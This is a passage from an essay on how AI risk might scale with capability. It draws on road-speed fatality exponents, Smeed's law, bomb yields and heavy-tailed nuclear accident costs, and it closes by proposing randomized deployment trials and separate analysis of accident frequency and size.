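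After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the median cost of an accident also fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the distribution of costs developed an extremely heavy tail, with an α of 0.5 to 0.6. Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima disaster together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Nuclear power would have appeared to be getting safer if judged by the number of accidents or their typical cost, but more dangerous if judged by total cost.

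Safety measures changed throughout the period, often in response to accidents. According to Wheatley and colleagues' 2015 preprint, a 1957 fire at Windscale in England encouraged designers to put several barriers between the fuel and the outside world, and the Three Mile Island accident led to full-scale simulators for training operators. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better control of a complex system may suppress small accidents but make extreme ones more frequent or larger. Fuller reporting of small accidents could also explain the lower median, though not the heavy tail.

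The evidence for a change in the tail is thin. It rests on 44 accidents above $20 million before 1980 and 59 after, and Clauset and colleagues found that samples of that size are too small to rule out other distributions. A tail that heavy also makes the expected cost depend on how large a single accident is assumed to get. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, the average yearly loss in the preprint is about $1.5 billion. If the limit is ten times higher, the average is about $5.5 billion.

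The largest releases of radiation may form a separate class. On the preprint's scale, each step means ten times as much radiation. Four accidents scored between 7 and 8, while all the others scored 5 or less. This gap suggests that an accident can run out of control once it passes a certain point. That threshold would be in how the accident develops, not in how advanced the reactor is.

Engineers' estimates did not show the heavy tail. These estimates multiply the probabilities of each step in an accident, much as SaferAI does for cyberattacks. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found that this method made losses above $1 billion look far rarer than they have been. Defenders of the method reply that many of these analyses leave out external causes such as earthquakes. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, a later study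 of events that could have led to accidents, attributes 95 percent of the risk to external causes.

### Choosing a comparison means choosing an exponent

The table compares these cases. The last column shows how a tenfold increase in AI capability would change risk if each case's exponent applied to AI.

| Relationship | Range of the data | Did safety measures change? | Exponent | Effect of a tenfold increase |
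|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic speed and fatal crashes | About 40 to 115 km/h | Little within each study | 4.1 rural, 2.6 urban | × 12,600 or × 400 |
| Bomb yield and area destroyed | 13 kilotons to 58 megatons | Not relevant to the blast | 0.67 | × 4.6 |
| Vehicles and road deaths, 1938 | Up to 230 vehicles per 1,000 people | They differed between countries | 0.33 | × 2.2 |
| Vehicles and road deaths, 1965 to 1998 | Includes much higher vehicle ownership | Yes | −0.06 | × 0.87 |
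| Nuclear accidents | No technical quantity varied systematically | Yes, after major accidents | None | None |

Each of these comparisons is defensible. AI leaves people less time to react, as speed does, and can multiply the damage one person does, as a bomb can. Like the car, it is a consumer product that society learns to regulate as it spreads. Like a reactor, it is a complex system in which a rare accident may do more harm than all the others combined. But none of these similarities determines the exponent relating AI risk to capability. People can therefore choose the comparison that supports what they already expect, citing road speed if they think risk will soar, and Smeed's law or its failure if they think it will level off.

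Even for road speed, the exponent depends on the measure used. Fatal crashes grow as the fourth power of speed, or equivalently as the square of kinetic energy. Anyone applying the speed exponent to AI would first have to decide whether time horizon, training compute or something else corresponds to speed, and the road data provide no basis for that choice.

Speed and yield are also single quantities, whereas AI capability consists of many skills that can improve at different rates. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra improved greatly at attacking networks but hardly at all at evading detection. Engineers can explain why a faster car hits harder, but AI researchers have no similar explanation of why a more capable model should do more harm per task. Their experiments have found that harmful behaviour rises with capability in some model families and falls in others.

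Nilsson's exponents describe the effect of speed when the amount of traffic and everything else stay constant. This is roughly true when a government raises a speed limit, because mostly the same people drive the same cars along the same road. But a more capable AI model attracts new users, who give it new kinds of work and wider permissions, so applying the exponents to AI as people use it would leave out much of what changes.

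Capability can also reduce risk directly. A more capable model can help fix software flaws as well as exploit them, whereas driving faster does not improve a car's brakes. AI capability is partly like a car's speed and partly like the quality of its brakes and driver, so even the sign of the exponent is uncertain.

A steeper curve is not always worse, because safeguards could raise the exponent while reducing harm, as Elvik and colleagues suggest for cars. Suppose a model at capability 1 causes 10 units of harm and one at capability 2 causes 20, which gives an exponent of 1. A new safeguard prevents 90 percent of the harm from the first model and 50 percent from the second. Harm falls to 1 and 10 units, but the exponent rises to 3.3.

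### Methods that do carry over

AI researchers can still borrow the methods of road-safety research. A company could randomly give half its customers a new model and the other half the old one, with the same permissions and safeguards, and compare harmful mistakes per task. This would be close to a speed-limit trial with control roads. It would work for common harms, such as deleted files or wrong payments. Counting minor and serious mistakes separately would show whether they rise or fall with capability by different exponents.

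Road research also suggests how much data such a study needs. Nilsson compared similar Swedish roads with average speeds from 89 to 111 km/h. The roads had 186 fatal crashes in about 23 billion vehicle-kilometres, which gave an exponent of 3.89, plus or minus 2.44. A straight line fitted almost as well as the power law, with an R² of 0.37 against 0.42. The main difficulty was the narrow range of speeds. If the same number of crashes had been spread over a fourfold range, the margin would have been about 0.4. AI researchers can easily find models whose time horizons differ more than fourfold, so keeping everything else equal is harder for them than finding a wide enough range.

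Researchers studying AI risk can analyse the frequency of accidents separately from their size, as Wheatley and colleagues did for nuclear power. If they had combined the two in a single yearly total, Chernobyl and Fukushima would have hidden the fall in the accident rate. Models built from estimated probabilities are also worth checking against losses that have already occurred, since the nuclear engineers' models were most wrong about the largest accidents.

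The warning about extrapolation applies most directly to AI. Elvik and colleagues had only two estimates for roads with initial speeds between 110 and 120 km/h, and these gave an average exponent of 16. A curve joining all their estimates implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would prevent 95 percent of deaths. They judged this implausible, and their best estimates come from speeds of 95 km/h or less. Anyone who extends a curve to AI systems far more capable than today's lacks similar knowledge of which results are plausible.
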